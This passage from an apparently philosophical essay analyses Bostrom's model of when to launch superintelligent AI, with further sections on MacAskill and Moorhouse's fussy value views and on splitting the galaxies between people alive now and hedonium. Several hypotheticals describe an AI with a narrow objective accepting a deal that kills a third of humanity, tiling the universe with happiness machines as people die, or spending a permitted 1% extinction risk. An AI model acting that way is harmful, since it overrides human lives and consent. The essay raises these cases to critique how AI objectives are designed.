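| After 5 years | 12.1% | 1,090 | 87% |
| After 10 years | 7.4% | 1,019 | 92% |
| After 30 years | 1.0% | 675 | 96% |

Waiting 30 years to launch a superintelligent AI would shorten existing people's expected lifespan by about 40%, mostly because more than half of them would die before the launch. But launching on the best date for them is only slightly better than launching somewhat earlier or later. Compared with launching today, waiting three and a half months adds only seven or eight weeks to an expected lifespan of 1,120 years, and waiting five years reduces it by less than 3%.

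The table below shows how the best waits change when one input changes at a time. The death rate of existing people includes the background risk, so changing that risk affects both columns.

| Change | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for the survival of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 months | 30 years |
| Risk starts at 5% | Launch now | 16 years |
| Risk starts at 50% | 9.5 years | 39 years |
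| Risk falls at 5% a year | Launch now | 46 years |
| Risk falls at 20% a year | 3.1 years | 18 years |
| Background risk is 1% a year | Launch now | 8 years |
| Background risk is 0.01% a year | 7 months | 53 years |
| People die at half the rate before launch | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| Success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400 | 11 years | 30 years |

Slower safety progress widens the gap between the best waits under the two objectives. If progress is only 5% a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile for existing people, while civilisation needs a longer wait to reach an acceptable risk. The best wait for civilisation depends most on the background risk, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. It depends less on whether safety work can keep improving the system indefinitely. Even if the AI's risk can never fall below 5%, the best wait is still about 28 years.

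The answer for existing people assumes too high a death rate. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of people die each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so far fewer of them would die during a short wait than the model implies. The launch rule depends on the death rate at the time, and at 0.8% existing people should wait until the risk falls to about 6.5%, which takes 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, though still years, because the death rate of this group rises as they age.

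Both models also assume a single decision-maker. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* points out that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and will therefore take bigger risks. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch an AGI once the risk of doing so fell to 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If it cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, the government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1%.

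### Pausing at the last moment

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Until a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of rapid progress then, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the technology is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. If the risk is 20% today, existing people do best with a pause of about nine months once the system is ready. If they could also speed up its development, they would do better still to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to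 berth". They would lose five years of slow progress in reducing the risk, but the fast progress would come sooner.

If the objective is the survival of civilisation, the best pause on the same schedule is much longer, at about 20 years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it is worth waiting through even the final stage of slow progress until the AI risk falls below about 5%. There is also no reason to hurry towards the technology, because early research cuts the risk by 5% a year, faster than late research does.

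A pause can also provide information. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 90% risk fails nine times in ten. Such tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A decision-maker still does better by launching early after good results and late after bad ones than by fixing a date in advance, but only if the decision-maker is willing to stop when the tests go badly.

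The case for speed is weaker if people can stay alive without superintelligence. If medicine brought death rates down to the post-launch level as soon as the system was ready, existing people could benefit from a longer wait. Bostrom's best pause is then 5.1 years, assuming a starting risk of 20%, a discount rate of 1.5% and no years of research beforehand. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main results assume none. In his replies to readers, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, and so would cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone signs up for them.

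### The young, the old and the worst off

Averaging across people obscures a conflict between those with different amounts of time left to live. In the worked case, someone with 60 years left does best with a launch delay of almost four years, while someone with ten years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below about 50%.

The conflict is sharper with realistic death rates. Bostrom's model gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old after a successful launch, although healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have that rate. At first, they lose no life expectancy by waiting, only whatever improvement in quality of life superintelligence would bring. But if the launch failed, they would lose more years than anyone else.

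People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. This depends on who counts as worse off. If the worse off are those with the fewest years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. The young get the extra weight if the standard is instead how few years someone has lived so far. Bostrom rejects this second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which gives the two equal claims.

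Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup, which is full after about 70 years. On this view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young could lose most of what matters to them, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks the view is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

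But his argument from priority looks at who is badly off *before* the launch. If it fails, the worst-off people will be those it kills, and the young among them will have had the shortest lives of all. A prioritarian who judges outcomes should give their loss extra weight. Take a 33-year-old who would otherwise live to 73, and count the logarithm of total lifespan instead of the lifespan itself. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to

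$$\frac{\ln 1433 - \ln 73}{\ln 1433 - \ln 33} \approx 79\%.$$

A more sharply curved function would lower it further. Priority to the worse off therefore doesn't clearly favour speed, because it strengthens the claim of the sick to an early launch but also strengthens everyone's claim to a safe one.

### A deal with the same arithmetic

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom writes that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when superintelligence is launched. One reader used this to construct a deal that is equivalent in the model. In this deal, 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years, whereas the original gamble carries a 97% chance that everyone dies. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 that people have now. The reader expected nearly everyone to find this deal reprehensible. But anyone who cares even slightly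 about future generations should prefer it to the original gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. So if this deal is horrible, the original gamble can hardly be a good idea.

Bostrom replied that the 97% risk is only the point at which a launch stops increasing life expectancy, in a model that leaves out distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, and that he does not call that level of risk acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave some people with vastly more than others, which egalitarians dislike even when everyone had an equal chance.

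These are good reasons to treat the deals differently, but the model includes none of them. The reader also noted that the problem remains when waiting is possible. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, existing people maximise their life expectancy by launching when it reaches 32%, and the equivalent deal kills about a third of humanity for certain. A person using the model can decline that deal for other reasons, but an AI whose whole objective was the expected life-years of existing people would accept it unless it also had a constraint against killing.

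### What people want besides long lives

In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have time to wait, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He thinks these family concerns roughly cancel out.

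This reply works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because no similar wish offsets it. Bostrom conceded that such wishes belong in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. But if desire theories of welfare are correct, people who want humanity to have a future are worse off if it has none, so an objective that covers only existing people should still count extinction as a further loss to them.

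How much this wish should count depends on how strong it is. Another commenter doubted that it is strong, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Both could be right, since people may care about humanity's future without being willing to give up much for it.

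Even a modest willingness to sacrifice lifespan for future generations would justify a much longer wait before launch, because the life expectancy of existing people falls slowly at first as launch is delayed. One reader adapted the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. In the worked case, they would accept a wait of about ten and a half years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 7%.

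The same critic thought the whole perspective was unreasonable, arguing that if earlier generations had adopted it, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This objection is slightly unfair, because the model favours a gamble only if the chance of success is high enough. But with 1,400 years to gain and 40 to lose, a 3% chance is high enough when the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom said he wouldn't claim that the perspective is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complex view, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies.

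### Using the model to set policy

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doesn't think this excuse is good enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish the case for existing people now and leaving the case for future generations to a later paper that may never appear. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Launching anyway because it is good for them would be a kind of paternalism. Haggstrom wants informed consent instead, at least from a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions it. He dreads policymakers taking the paper literally.

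Bostrom states that his analysis implies no particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly designed pause could make things worse. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Research could move to the military or to less careful countries. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. The pause could also turn into a permanent ban. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when competitors catch up.

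Bostrom's caveats are sensible, but most of the dangers he lists are dangers of slowing down. The paper also draws its comparison with surgery without repeating that the comparison applies only from the perspective of existing people. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom admitted that this was plausible.

Bostrom also told Kulveit that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help the patient decide. But a single decision about superintelligence would affect eight billion people. If each of them voted only to maximise their own life expectancy in the worked case, everyone with more than about 39 years left would vote to wait. The median person is a little over 30, so even with Bostrom's constant death rates, a small majority would probably want some delay. With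 actual death rates, which are very low for most young and middle-aged people, the majority would be larger and would want to wait for years.

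## How much long-run value each objective secures

Suppose the launch succeeds and everyone gets the life they want. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call a future like this *common-sense utopia* in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

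If the objective is the welfare of people alive today, a future with a single thriving society may be nearly ideal. It isn't on the total view, because civilisation could eventually reach about $10^{22}$ stars. If each star could support a similar society, a single one would have one part in $10^{22}$ of the possible value.

The favourable verdict assumes that extra resources bring diminishing returns within a single life. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or two and a half for each person now alive. If a life kept improving in proportion to the resources spent on it, everyone in common-sense utopia would also miss out on nearly all the value their lives could have. But if extra years are worth less and less to the person living them, as Chappell's reply to the utility monster suggests, a very long and happy life in one solar system may be close to the best anyone can have.

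### Measuring futures with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill give near-term extinction ($E$) a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* ($B$) a value of 1. By the best feasible future they mean one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of any other future $F$ is the probability $p$ at which a gamble between $B$ and $E$ is exactly as good as having $F$ for certain:

$$v(F) = p \quad \text{when} \quad F \sim pB + (1-p)E.$$

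If common-sense utopia is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A future with a value above 0.5 is *mostly great*, and one above 0.9 is a eutopia.

A moral view is *easygoing* if many likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *fussy* if hardly any are (say, fewer than 1%). "Likely" here means likely if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views are fussy.

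Whether a view is fussy affects what an AI should work on. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, imagines that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future will be worth 0.1, where an ideal future is worth 1. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.02, while making every surviving future ideal would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. An easygoing view reverses these priorities. If survival leads to a future worth 0.95, removing the risk would add 0.19 and perfecting the future would add only 0.04.

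### Value that keeps adding up

On a *linear* view, such as the total view, the value civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources, so a mostly great future has to use most of the resources within reach. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Securing all the possible value requires civilisation to use every galaxy as efficiently as possible, which for a hedonist means making hedonium. If free and happy people produce 1% as much value as hedonium from the same resources, a universe full of them is worth 0.01 on a scale where a universe full of hedonium is worth 1.

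How fussy this makes a linear view depends on how much better the best use of resources is than merely good uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a huge gap, because wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all show gaps like this. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In a survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, and they admit that Russell was probably exaggerating. But even a modest gap would make a linear view fussy, because a universe used at less than half the best efficiency is already not mostly great.

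### Value with a ceiling

Linear views are also fanatical. They imply that a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Capping value can avoid this, depending on what is capped.

The ceiling on value could apply to the universe as a whole. One curve with a ceiling is $\varphi(x) = x/(1+|x|)$, where one unit is the value of a common-sense utopia around one star. In an otherwise empty universe, the first unit gets halfway to the ceiling, and the next ten thousand together can add no more than the first did. But if distant aliens have already produced a trillion units, one more unit adds about $10^{-24}$, and ten thousand more add ten thousand times as much. The curve is practically a straight line within the small range that humanity can affect, so the view is as fussy as a linear one.

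The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, but this gives odd results when the value of the rest of the universe is uncertain. Suppose that value is either 0 or 10, with even odds. One action adds 1 in both cases, so the total is 1 or 11. Another adds 11.1 in the first case and subtracts 8.9 in the second, so the total is 11.1 or 1.1. The second action offers better prospects for the universe, but an AI that applied $\varphi$ to its own contribution would choose the first, because its expected score is 0.5 and the second's is about 0.01.

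Even if a designer accepts this, the AI still needs a way to combine the amount of good, $g$, with the amount of bad, $b$. It can apply the curve to each separately and add the results, $\varphi(g) + \varphi(-b)$, or subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve once, $\varphi(g-b)$.

| Future | Separately | Jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All $10^{22}$ stars, nothing bad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
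| All stars, one of them as bad as the utopia is good | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All stars, 99 of them that bad | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| A million galaxies of good, a million of bad, plus one utopia | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Counting separately makes the view fussy about suffering. One bad star in $10^{22}$ is enough to take the future just below the mostly-great threshold. The same share of the world's current wealth, about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

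Counting jointly gives an easygoing view, but the last row is hard to believe, because adding one pleasant solar system to two million galaxies raises the value from 0 to 0.5. The view may also favour extinction if there is no limit on how bad things can get. For example, if the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of the worst future outweighs an otherwise certain chance of the best.

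Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible group. But they sort views by how value grows with resources, and by that test a view that counts only a fixed list of existing people is also easygoing. Eight billion people can use only limited resources if extra years are worth less and less to them. This view ignores the suffering of anyone an AI creates, which is a serious fault, but it is still easygoing for a designer who has accepted it for other reasons.

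### Five factors multiplied together

Why would a single flaw ruin a future in which people are free and happy? Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model. The value of the future is the product of several factors, such as how well it treats digital minds, how varied it is and whether its population is the right size. Each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. Every score is equally likely, and no factor affects another. The average score is 0.5, so with five factors the average value is

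$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03.$$

Three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, while the best one in ten thousand reach about 0.64. With 0.64 as the benchmark, the average future achieves 5% of what was feasible. Only about one future in 160 is mostly great.

When scores are multiplied, a single low one can make the result low. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. Many small flaws can also greatly reduce the product. Brobin (2026) points out in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that ten factors at 0.9 multiply to 0.35.

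The result depends heavily on how the scores combine.

| Five scores between 0 and 1 | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Chance of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, each independent | 5% | 0.6% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged, each independent | 55% | 62% |

The middle row matters because the factors may well be connected. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about population ethics too. The bottom row uses the same scores as the top row but gives an easygoing view, so most of the pessimism comes from multiplying the scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with examples such as a future of happy, free clones, which they think falls far short despite doing well on most factors. Someone who thinks the clones' happiness is still worth a great deal will prefer to add the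 scores.

Past moral blind spots, such as slavery, are another argument for fragility, and many moral outlooks see comparable wrongs today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and animal advocates point to the tens of billions of animals living in misery on farms. These examples are good evidence that people overlook terrible wrongs, but weaker evidence that value is multiplicative, so that one serious flaw can remove most of it. Someone can think the present is deeply flawed without thinking it has lost nearly all its value.

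The scores also can't be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. And it describes a world where nobody is steering towards the best outcome, whereas an AI with an end-state objective would steer very hard.

In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum summary of the essay, Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility undermines the case for trying to improve the future. If value depends on very many factors, fixing a few still leaves almost all of it lost, so it would be better to protect the worlds that would get things right anyway. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. Perfecting one factor doubles the average value in either case, but with five factors the average rises from 3% to 6%, while with a hundred it stays below one part in $10^{29}$.

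### The 60–40 gamble

If common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, its value is below 0.5. A 60% chance of eutopia is worth at least $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, so it is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, even with a 40% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia over a 10% chance of the best feasible future, but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

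Even someone who holds a fussy view need not take the gamble. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish hoping for an outcome from choosing it, since someone can think the gamble more valuable and still think it very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives. An AI that maximises expected value would take the gamble unless its designer had added a rule against such gambles.

One can also deny that the gamble is better. Value on this scale is defined by gambles, so anyone who judges the certain utopia better than the 60–40 gamble thereby values the utopia above 0.54. That is then evidence against the fussy view, and the view's defenders need an independent reason to distrust the judgement. Their best reason is that people are bad at imagining scale, and nobody can picture 20 billion galaxies. But a person could understand the numbers perfectly, agree that the larger future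 contains $10^{22}$ times as much welfare, and still deny that it is worth such a risk. Sen similarly objected to Harsanyi that a number representing how good gambles are may not measure amounts of welfare.

### Futures that don't fit on one scale

The scale also requires that every pair of gambles can be ranked, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "a very substantive assumption". If common-sense utopia is neither better nor worse than a universe of hedonium, nor exactly as good, there may be no single probability that measures its value. Suppose the utopia can't be ranked against any gamble that gives between a 20% and 90% chance of the best feasible future. Then it isn't clear whether the utopia counts as mostly great, and an AI that was told to reach a value of 0.5 and produced this utopia couldn't tell whether it had succeeded.

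Uncertainty about which view is correct leads to a similar problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an AI-sized choice between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They consider three views:

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
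|---|---|---|
| No limits on value | 0.0001 | −1 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.8 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 |

If each view has a probability of one-third, and eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the cautious plan has an average value of 0.53 and the ambitious plan −333. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. One could argue instead that the worst future should be equally bad on the first and third views, since suffering counts without limit on both. Multiplying the first view's values by 10,000 does this, and the averages become 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

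Only the exchange rate between moral theories has changed, and there is no agreed standard for setting it. An AI that ranked the two plans only when all three views agreed wouldn't rank them, because the first view favours ambition and the other two favour caution.

### A future without complaints

A lack of complaints doesn't prove that all is well in common-sense utopia. Nobody there wishes that the universe held more people, and those who never exist can't object. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre lives. A society might also ban the best experiences as unnatural, or own digital minds that have learned to accept being owned. In these last three cases, someone is worse off than they could have been, and an individual-welfare objective that covers them can count the loss if its theory of welfare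 is good enough.

A small population is different, because making it larger might benefit nobody who already exists. On linear views, the small population accounts for most of the shortfall. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, common-sense utopia's value as a share of the best feasible future fell by the same factor, though no one living in it would have been worse off. A person-affecting view can reasonably deny that having a small population is a shortfall.

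In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that the joy and freedom in a future worth 0.00001 on this scale would be real and could exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far, even though such a low number may make that future sound barren.

### Reaching the wrong target

An AI with an end-state objective might fill the universe with what its designer mistakenly considered best. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples is a future of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. An AI could build them everywhere, and the people now alive could die in the process.

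| If this view is correct | Common-sense utopia | Happiness machines everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure matters, with no ceiling | Almost 0 | About 1 |
| Autonomy and growth are essential, with no ceiling | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Autonomy and growth are essential, with a low ceiling | 0.8 | Almost 0 |
| Only people now alive count | Close to 1 | 0 |

The second row is troubling because the people who lose a wonderful future barely affect the calculation. If value has no ceiling, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on that scale, so replacing it with something worthless loses almost no value. An AI with a linear objective would therefore aim for the machines even if it thought them almost certainly worthless. With $10^{22}$ stars to fill, any probability above one in $10^{22}$ that they are valuable would be enough.

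The calculation changes if the wrong target is worse than nothing. An AI might, for instance, run its new civilisation on vast numbers of digital workers that it wrongly takes to be unconscious. If the wrong target is $L$ times as bad as the right one is good, aiming for it is better than extinction only if the chance $c$ of being right satisfies

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. If the wrong target contained as much suffering as the right one would contain happiness, the AI would need to be at least 80% to 91% sure that its target was the right one. No theory of value has close to that much support among philosophers.

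A wrong target could also be permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of space settlement to claim essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. Brobin summarises other ways values could become fixed, including AI-run institutions that nobody can overthrow and digital minds whose values don't change for millions of years. Even on a linear view, then, reaching the wrong target is much worse than waiting, because it removes the chance of finding the right one. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake, so he favours viatopia.

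In the discussion thread, a reader named Rafael accepted that most plausible views are fussy but asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss. He suggested making steady improvements to society instead. Moorhouse answered that considering whether an action makes great futures more likely is only a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value, which needn't be the right action. He hopes both approaches will lead to similar actions in practice, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

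That is plausible for people choosing among today's policies, but less so for a superintelligence, which has many more options and can pursue either approach much further. Rafael cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Dividing up the galaxies could be such a case. Giving everyone alive an equal share might please nearly everybody, but on a linear view it would waste most of the galaxies' value if the owners had no use for them and little opportunity to trade.

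## Serving both objectives at once

People alive now may want only a small part of space, while most end-state objectives call for as much of it as possible. If so, an AI could satisfy both almost completely by dividing the galaxies unequally.

Bostrom's compromise follows this plan by preserving the Milky Way for humans and animals and filling everywhere else with hedonium. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so each of the eight billion people alive today would have about a dozen. If there are a hundred billion other galaxies, as Bostrom assumes, a hedonist would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the hedonium that could otherwise be made.

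His count of galaxies may be too high. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) puts the number of reachable stars at $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$, equivalent to ten million to a billion galaxies the size of ours. The preserve would then take up between one part in ten million and one part in a billion of those stars, which is still a tiny share.

### A small fraction of an enormous amount

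Haggstrom objects that this fraction is irrelevant, since the choice affects only the Milky Way. He imagines Bostrom programming the final bit of a superintelligence, where that bit determines whether it spares the Milky Way. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, sparing the galaxy would be far worse than any other wrong ever committed on Earth.

One reply is that even the total view can favour the preserve. People who expect an AI to turn them into hedonium will try to stop it, so promising them a galaxy could make success more likely. If the promise raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$, it is worth making whenever

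$$p'\left(1 - 10^{-11}\right) > p.$$

A rise from 50% to 50.000000001% would be more than enough. This is a good argument for offering the preserve beforehand. It doesn't apply to Haggstrom's programmer, who already controls the outcome and no longer needs to persuade anyone.

Another reply concerns Haggstrom's comparison with a murderer who points out that seven billion people are still alive. Murder kills someone who exists, whereas choosing the preserve prevents happier beings from coming into existence. The all-hedonium option would kill eight billion people, so for anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to create, the comparison counts against Haggstrom's side. But this reply requires rejecting the moral theory that Bostrom's scenario assumes to be true, and Bostrom himself accepts that choosing the preserve means not putting morality first unconditionally. Haggstrom's objection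 therefore succeeds against someone who fully accepts the total view and has nothing to gain from a compromise. Few people are in that position. Haggstrom admits that even he might be seduced by the argument from fractions if he had to choose.

### When a small share is enough

Shulman and Bostrom propose a more generous split between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their politer name for digital utility monsters. They compare three policies:

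- A: Humans get all the resources.
- B: Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- C: Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

They estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B on the total view, and may be more than 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human perspective. 0.01% of a hundred billion galaxies is ten million, or one for every 800 people.

The 99.99% is arithmetic, but the 90% depends on how quickly people's wants are satisfied. Suppose the value of resources to people grows with the logarithm of the amount, starting from what they have today. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so owning $10^{22}$ stars would multiply humanity's resources by roughly $2 \times 10^{35}$. Under C, people give up four of those 35 factors of ten and keep about 89% of the possible gain. That is close to Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, and if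 value levels off faster than a logarithm, C does even better. Under the Milky Way preserve, people give up eleven factors of ten and keep about 69%.

If people's wants grew in proportion to resources, C would give them only 0.01% of what they could have. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that even selfish wants can grow this way. Someone might want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Others might want a larger galactic art installation than a rival's, and no division of space can satisfy two people who both want the larger one.

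Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn apply the same reasoning to government policy. In their example, the economy grows until 5% of world output can pay everyone $40,000 a year and provide futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year. World output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2018 level, depending on the price adjustment. Their calculation is correct for the income but omits the cost of the healthcare and entertainment, so the economy would have to grow somewhat more.

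In such a rich world, the step from no generosity to a little matters most. If an extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, raising its giving from zero to 0.1% would matter far more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. Similarly, a planner who cares only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while other ways of producing meat are expensive, but would end it once the economy was rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

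They require that a limited amount of resources can satisfy the want, and that nobody objects to it except because of the resources it would use. A dozen stars for each person probably meets both conditions, while a wish that nobody anywhere should make hedonium meets neither.

### Fixed limits

A designer still has to write the compromise into an objective. One way is to give the AI an end-state objective with a fixed limit that protects existing people:

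$$\text{maximise } V_{\text{end}}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i(x) \ge m \text{ for everyone alive now.}$$

Here $m$ is a guaranteed level of welfare. No amount of hedonium can justify letting anyone fall below it, but the AI has no reason to give anyone more than $m$. If $m$ is a comfortable life on Earth, people will get that, and the AI will use their dozen stars for something else.

Uncertainty makes the limit harder to state. No action can guarantee that everyone stays above $m$, since some people will die of disease even if the AI does nothing. A designer could instead require that the chance of a breach stay below, say, 1%. But an AI could then take the full 1% risk to make the final state a millionth better. If the breach were human extinction, the limit would allow 80 million expected deaths for that gain. A ban on killing would avoid some of this, because it restricts the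 AI's actions rather than outcomes, but it wouldn't require the AI to save anyone.

Digital minds could also put pressure on the limit later. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that treats humans and digital minds equally. If everyone receives the same amount, a fast-growing digital population could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If the payments are meant to benefit everyone equally, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Majority voting would give control of the arrangement to whichever minds copied themselves most.

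Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. To test whether this is fair, they ask whether we would accept similar rules for humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict reproduction. They also note that people already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. These comparisons make special protection for humans look reasonable, but they do less to justify designing minds to consent to it, which resembles making Bob content with the job he already has. Shulman and Bostrom accept that precisely controlling new minds' preferences may be objectionable in itself.

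### Weighted sums

Another way is to add the two objectives together with weights. Let $s$ be the share of resources that goes to people alive now, and suppose that its value to them is $s/(s+k)$, which rises quickly and then levels off near 1. The rest goes to the final state, whose value is proportional to its resources. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the people, the AI maximises

$$\lambda\,\frac{s}{s+k} + (1-\lambda)(1-s),$$

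and the best share is

$$s^* = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda k}{1-\lambda}} - k,$$

or zero if this is negative. Let $k$ be $10^{-13}$, so that a hundredth of a galaxy out of a hundred billion gives people half of what they could have.

| Weight on people alive now | Galaxies they get | Share of their possible value |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 31,600 | Over 99.9999% |
| 1% | 3,180 | Over 99.999% |
| One in a billion | 0.99 | 99% |
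| One in a trillion | 0.02 | 68% |
| One in ten trillion or less | None | 0% |

A weight of one in a billion is enough to produce the Milky Way preserve, but only because the formula gives the best outcome for eight billion people and the best use of a hundred billion galaxies the same value of 1. If the AI instead counts every life equally, eight billion people have a weight of less than $10^{-28}$ against Bostrom's $10^{38}$ computed lives, and they get nothing.

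Combining the two objectives in a weighted sum requires a common scale, but the method doesn't determine which one to use. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because it also leaves the weights open. The designer therefore has to settle the disagreement between the objectives in advance, through a choice of units that hides the decision.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a method, developed with Toby Ord, that does not need a common unit of value. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely one thinks the theory is to be correct. The delegates bargain and vote, and one does what the parliament decides. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) favours a version with *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.

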